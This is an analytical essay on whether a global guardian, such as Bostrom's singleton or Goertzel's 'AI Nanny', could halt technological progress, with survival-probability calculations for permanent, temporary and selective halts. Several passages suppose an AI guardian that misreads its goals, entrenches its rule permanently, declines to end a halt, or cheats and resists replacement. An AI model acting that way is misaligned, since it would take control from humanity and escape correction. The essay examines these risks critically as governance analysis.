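Suppose people decide to wait until the launch risk falls to 1.9%, the best point to launch in the original example, without knowing that half of the 20% risk can never be removed. Because the risk will never fall below 10%, they will wait for ever without intending to. By the model's standard, they should have launched after 34 years, at a risk of about 12%, when another year of research was no longer worth another year of background danger. To avoid this mistake, they would have to track how fast the risk was falling as well as how high it was.

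## What the models imply for a guardian that halts progress

A guardian is an agent or institution, such as a world government or a superintelligent AI, with the power to protect humanity worldwide and to forbid new technology. The theorem that a permanent halt is fatal assumes that only technology can change the hazard. A guardian is meant to change the hazard in other ways, so the theorem may not apply to one that stops progress for good.

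### Proposals for a guardian

The most general version is the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its world, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful friendly AI would each be a singleton. Such an AI might do little more than guarantee security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom favours a good singleton mainly because it could solve problems that rival states may never solve, such as arms races.

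Bostrom (2019) later described two powers that humanity would need if some inventions are black balls. One is policing good enough to stop any individual or small group preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to restrain states. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

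Policing would not stop governments from attacking one another, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might make wars worse. With both powers in place, though, he expects humanity could safely keep inventing in most cases, so he offers his guardian as an alternative to a general halt. He does not claim that its benefits outweigh its dangers, which include despotism.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes a guardian that would restrict technology for a limited time. This "AI Nanny" would surpass people in intelligence about as much as people surpass apes. It would control worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots, work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block any technology that threatened this work. Its design would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything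 that a large majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. People would use the time to work out how to create that AI well.

One premise of Goertzel's argument is that a permanent ban on new technology is undesirable. The abstract of his 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* nevertheless mentions a version of the nanny designed to prevent superintelligence forever.

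In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord proposes a "long reflection", a time after humanity reaches existential security when people can consider at leisure which future they want. Moral views have changed a great deal and may need to change further. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, notes that persecution has declined over the centuries but that people still inflict injustices on billions of animals in the meat industry. An irreversible decision made today could make current moral mistakes permanent.

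Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes supporters who suggest that the reflection last anywhere from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, with far more powerful technology than exists now. According to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, people would meanwhile postpone ambitious and potentially irreversible projects for using the universe's resources. A long reflection would be very different from stagnation at today's level of technology, but it would probably need something with a guardian's powers, because somebody would have to stop impatient groups from starting such projects early.

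### Three sources of danger under a permanent halt

None of these writers calculates how long humanity could expect to last under a guardian. The new calculations below apply the earlier survival arithmetic to that case, using illustrative hazards.

If a guardian halts technology permanently, the yearly hazard has three parts:

h = n + r + g

- n is the natural risk, for example from asteroids and supervolcanoes.
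- r is the leftover risk from existing technology, for example from nuclear weapons and known ways of making pathogens deadlier.
- g is the risk that the guardian itself fails or becomes corrupt in a way that causes an existential catastrophe.

If the sum stays constant, humanity lasts 1/h years on average, and survival forever is impossible.

The table compares four guardians. The hazards are in chances per million per year.

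| What the guardian does | n | r | g | Total | Average time until catastrophe | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bans research | 1 | 30 | 10 | 41 | 24,000 years | 66% | practically 0 |
| Also suppresses existing dangers | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 83,000 years | 89% | 0.0006% |
| Also prevents most natural disasters | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 11.1 | 90,000 years | 89% | 0.0015% |
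| Reduces all three risks almost to nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 10 million years | 99.9% | 90% |

The remaining risk in the top row is Ord's 0.3% a century for existing dangers. Suppressing these dangers more than triples humanity's expected future. Preventing natural disasters as well adds little, because most of the danger then comes from the guardian itself.

For humanity to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the total hazard has to be about one in ten million a year. Natural risk alone might be too high, since its estimated ceiling, 1 in 870,000 a year, is about eleven times as large. A guardian with this aim would probably need to deflect asteroids and protect people from supervolcanoes, and it might never learn how to do the latter if it halted technology today.

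The same calculation applies to a long reflection. If people wanted to reflect for 10,000 years and accept a total risk of 1%, the risk each year could be no more than about one in a million. Natural risk alone would slightly exceed that limit if it were at its ceiling. Over a million years, natural risk at that ceiling would create a 68% chance of catastrophe.

The remaining risk is hard to remove by policing alone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried once in 80 years to release a pathogen that could end humanity, the guardian would face 100 attempts a year. To keep the hazard from these attempts below one in ten million a year, it would have to miss fewer than one attempt in a billion.

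No police force has a record close to that. The guardian could make the task easier by controlling the necessary equipment, or by using vaccines and protective shelters to limit the damage from any attempt it missed. Defenses that limit damage matter more than perfect surveillance because they let humanity survive some of the guardian's failures.

### How a guardian could fail

With a singleton, Bostrom writes, "all the eggs are in one basket". A country that adopts a ruinous system may lose people and influence to its neighbors, and reformers can copy a better example from abroad. A singleton has no neighbors, so it loses these corrections. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could preserve some of them by keeping different kinds of society within its borders.

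Not every failure would be an existential catastrophe. If the guardian collapsed, people might return to the dangers they faced before, or build another guardian. The risk g is therefore the rate of failure multiplied by the share of failures that are fatal. If a guardian failed once every 10,000 years, which is longer than any human government has lasted, and one failure in ten was fatal, g would be 10 in a million, the figure used in the table. For g to be 0.04 in a million, as in the bottom row, the guardian could fail only once every 2.5 million years, assuming the same share of failures were fatal.

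An AI guardian might be more durable than a human one. Goertzel argues that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals would have no reason to become greedy. He worries more that it might misinterpret its goals. As a safeguard, he would require it to take seriously any thoughtful suggestion that it had misinterpreted them, though he admits it might misinterpret that instruction too.

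He also thinks restraining an AI would be easier if its designers could specify its goals explicitly, and harder if they didn't understand well how it worked. This counts against his plan today, because the leading AI systems are trained neural networks whose goals nobody specifies explicitly.

A durable guardian can also make things worse. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton stable forever. If it enslaved humanity, its permanence would make its rule an existential catastrophe. Even a well-meaning guardian could do great harm by being too cautious. Ord told Fitch that institutions built on the assumption that humanity must never fail, even once, might overreach without anybody noticing, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

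### Whether to halt or go on

Suppose that a guardian can hold the hazard at h₀ forever by halting technology. Alternatively, it can let humanity go on to a more advanced and safer level, where the hazard is h₁. Getting there carries a one-off risk of catastrophe, p. Halting gives an expected future of 1/h₀ years, and going on gives (1 − p)/h₁. Going on therefore lasts longer on average if

p < 1 − h₁/h₀

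This has the same form as the threshold in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares individuals' yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Here the hazards are to humanity as a whole, so the result does not depend on everyone eventually dying.

If h₀ is one in 10,000 a year and h₁ is one in a million, going on gives the longer expected future as long as p is below 99%. But someone who wants to know only whether humanity will still exist after T years should use a different test:

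p < 1 − e^(−(h₀ − h₁)T)

| Years that count | Chance of survival if the guardian halts | Chance if it goes on and p is 20% | Highest p at which going on is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 80.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 79.9% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 79.2% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 72.4% | 99.995% |

Over 1,000 years, continuing progress is safer than halting it only if the transition carries a risk below about 9%. If the risk is 20%, a society that halts is more likely to have survived than one that continues at any date in roughly the first 2,250 years.

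The horizon matters this much because people face the whole transition risk at once, while the benefit of a lower hazard builds up slowly. Over a century, halting carries only a 1% chance of catastrophe, so better technology could lower that risk by at most one percentage point. Over 100,000 years, halting almost certainly ends in catastrophe, so nearly any chance of reaching a safer level is better.

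The average behind the 99% threshold can also mislead. Suppose the transition had a 98% chance of killing everyone. Going ahead would still give humanity an expected future of 20,000 years, twice as long as halting. But that average comes entirely from the 2% chance of surviving the transition and lasting about a million years. Halting would give humanity an even chance of lasting at least 6,900 years. A guardian told to maximize expected duration would take the gamble, even though hardly anybody living under the guardian would agree to it.

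### When the guardian's reliability is uncertain

Nobody could know a new guardian's hazard in advance. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that it is one in a million a year and a 90% chance that it is one in a thousand. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then

0.1 × e^(−0.01) + 0.9 × e^(−10) ≈ 9.9%

Nearly all of this chance of survival comes from the possibility that the guardian is reliable. If it is unreliable, humanity has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting that long. Averaging the two hazard rates before calculating survival would give a hazard of about 0.09% a year and a survival chance of only 0.012%, which is roughly 800 times too low.

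Survival is also evidence that the guardian is reliable. People should raise their credence in the lower hazard from 10% to 23% after 1,000 years without a catastrophe, and to 94% after 5,000 years. By then, their estimate of the yearly hazard would have fallen from 0.09% to about 0.006%, even though the world had become no safer. A long record without catastrophe would thus be a good reason to trust a guardian, but most societies that tried this one would not survive long enough to see it.

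The falling estimate does not give people any chance of surviving forever, because both hazards they consider are constant and above zero. To have a chance, they would need some credence in a hazard that falls fast enough for the total risk to be finite. If they assigned such a hazard a probability of 10%, their chance of long-run survival could be as high as 10%.

Uncertainty about whether the guardian is reliable changes the comparison with continued progress. Suppose again that the transition has a 20% risk and leads to a hazard of one in a million a year. Over the next 10,000 years, halting is safer only if the guardian is at least 80% likely to be reliable. Over 1,000 years, a 68% chance is enough. Over a century, halting is safer even if the guardian is certain to be unreliable, because a hazard of one in a thousand a year adds up to less than 10%.

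### Whether the case against stagnation applies to a guardian

How far Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem applies to a guardian depends on what the guardian does about the dangers that already exist.

A guardian that only banned research would prevent the transition risk of new discoveries, but the state risk would continue much as the theorem describes.

A guardian that suppressed existing dangers might end the time of perils by itself. Bostrom points out that effective global governance could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. The guardian could also close laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. If it halted progress after that, it would do so in a much safer world. A society facing a hazard of one in ten million a year is hardly in peril, although the hazard would still have to keep falling for humanity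 to survive forever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner could reply that the guardian is an advance in technology, since they use "technology" broadly. Humanity would then have to keep progressing until it could build a good guardian, and the case against stagnation would be a case against stopping too early. This reply is reasonable if the guardian is a superintelligent AI, which nobody can yet make safe. It is weaker if the guardian is a treaty organization with strong inspection powers, because governments could create one with existing technology.

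The argument from wealth applies even less well to a guardian that already puts safety first, because it would not need to become richer to want safety. It could immediately impose the policy of the earlier planner who did not discount the future, which cut the hazard to about 0.003% a year by giving up 83% of consumption.

People might hate giving up four-fifths of their income to a guardian. Goertzel's nanny would strongly avoid anything that a large majority opposed, so it would have to persuade them first. A guardian that needs consent can spend on safety only what people are willing to give up, so the wealth mechanism still partly applies to it. If a guardian ignores consent, it escapes the mechanism but is much closer to the tyranny that people would want it to prevent.

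In the Kuznets model, dividing the world into twenty countries did the most harm, cutting the chance of long-run survival from 65% to 2%. A guardian could also restore the 65% chance by making the countries cooperate, without halting progress. Anyone who accepts the model therefore has a strong reason to want global governance, but much less reason to want it to halt progress.

### A guardian that goes on learning

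A guardian might forbid research by others and continue its own. Humanity's knowledge would then keep growing, and the theorem about stagnation would not apply. Even very slow improvement could be enough to give humanity a chance of surviving forever. If the total hazard starts at one in 10,000 a year and falls by 1% every century, the hazard summed over all time is about 1, which gives a 37% chance of surviving forever. If it falls by 1% every decade, the chance is about 90%.

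This works only if every part of the hazard keeps falling. A guardian might steadily improve its defenses against pathogens while remaining just as likely to become corrupt. If an annual risk of one in a million could never be removed, humanity would last no more than a million years on average, however good the other defenses became. Ord is hopeful in a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, where he writes that institutions built now could lower the risk in many later centuries, and that there may be only a limited number of new human-made dangers.

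Research by a guardian would carry its own transition risk, since a virus can escape from an official laboratory as easily as from a private one. As the only researcher, the guardian would have no rivals to race against, but outsiders would gradually lose the ability to check what it was doing.

They might also lose some of their ability to think. The EA Forum essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that practical work rewards openness to evidence and careful reasoning, habits that then improve moral thought. Without growth or competition, people would fight over a fixed stock of resources and use moral arguments to win a larger share. The essay cites Japan's centuries of isolation, which as far as its author knows produced no great intellectual advance. One country's history is weak evidence, and the essay admits that the long reflection may not prohibit economic growth.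 But the worry is serious for Goertzel's plan, because his nanny's restrictions are supposed to give people time to think better.

In a LessWrong discussion titled *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, a reader raised a related difficulty with his plan. The more intelligent AI due to take over after 200 years would also be a threatening technology, and preparing it would take research and prototypes. The nanny would have to ban this research while making sure that somebody did it. It could run the project itself or license a closely supervised group, but then it would decide what its successor was like.

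### What a temporary guardian is worth

A temporary guardian could improve the odds of survival in the earlier example, where a superintelligence's launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait was 46 years, which gave a 94% chance of survival. If a guardian cut that hazard to 0.01% a year, humanity could wait 90 years and raise the chance to 99%. Waiting for Goertzel's full 200 years would lower it only to 98%.

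Creating the guardian might also cause a catastrophe. In this example, it is worth creating only if that risk is below about 5%. If the background hazard without a guardian were 1% a year, a risk of up to 19% would be acceptable, because waiting without one would then be more dangerous.

These limits are a particular problem for an AI guardian. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have argued that making a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully friendly superintelligence. If they are right, creating the guardian would carry much the same 20% risk as launching the superintelligence it was meant to postpone. Humanity's chance of survival would then be about 79%, slightly lower than if it had launched the superintelligence at once and much lower than if it had waited without a guardian.

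Goertzel believes that the nanny would be far easier to build, because it would not have to keep its goals while making itself vastly more intelligent. Even without that hard problem, its builders would still have to give the right goals to a machine that is already smarter than they are and controls the world's robots.

### Permanent, temporary and selective halts

The table continues the same example, but with a guardian that is assumed to exist already and to hold the background hazard at 0.01% a year. In the selective halt, the guardian forbids superintelligence but allows protective research, which removes all danger after 200 years. There is a 5% chance that the guardian lets a fatal discovery through during those 200 years.

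| Policy | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Permanent halt | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 200-year halt, with safety research | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 200-year halt, and nobody learns anything | 99% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Selective halt | 96% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

All three kinds of halt look good after a century. After 1,000 years, the permanent halt still does better than an immediate launch, so generations could live under it with no sign that it was a mistake. The temporary halt does best if people use it to make the launch safer, but is slightly worse than launching at once if they don't.

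The selective halt avoids the dangerous launch, but it relies on the guardian's judgment about which research is safe. If the chance of a fatal error were above about 18%, launching at once would give humanity better odds. The example also assumes that protective research can succeed without superintelligence; if it can't, the selective halt would permanently block the one discovery humanity needs.

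A halt is temporary only if it ends, and a guardian would be unusually able to keep it from ending. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares several ways of pausing AI. If the leading company slows down alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. An enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development can't continue elsewhere, and its enforcement system might drift toward totalitarianism. These dangers would be greatest under a guardian with worldwide power.

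Suppose the 200-year halt in the example might never end. For someone who cares about survival forever, the halt is better than launching at once only if the chance of its never ending is below about 18%. That limit rises to 29% for someone who counts only the next 10,000 years. For someone who counts only the next 1,000, the halt is better whatever the chance, because even a permanent halt gives better odds of survival over that time than launching does. The people best placed to insist that the halt end would therefore have little reason of their own to do so.

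Goertzel proposes writing an end date into the guardian's goals, but as with any fixed date, the successor might not be ready by then. A better rule would let the guardian extend the halt only while the risk of the next step was falling faster than the background danger was building up, and would require it to publish the evidence. People would also need some way to replace the guardian if it cheated. Making it replaceable would make it less stable and might raise the risk of failure, but if nobody could remove it, only its own goals would give it a reason to keep its promise to leave.
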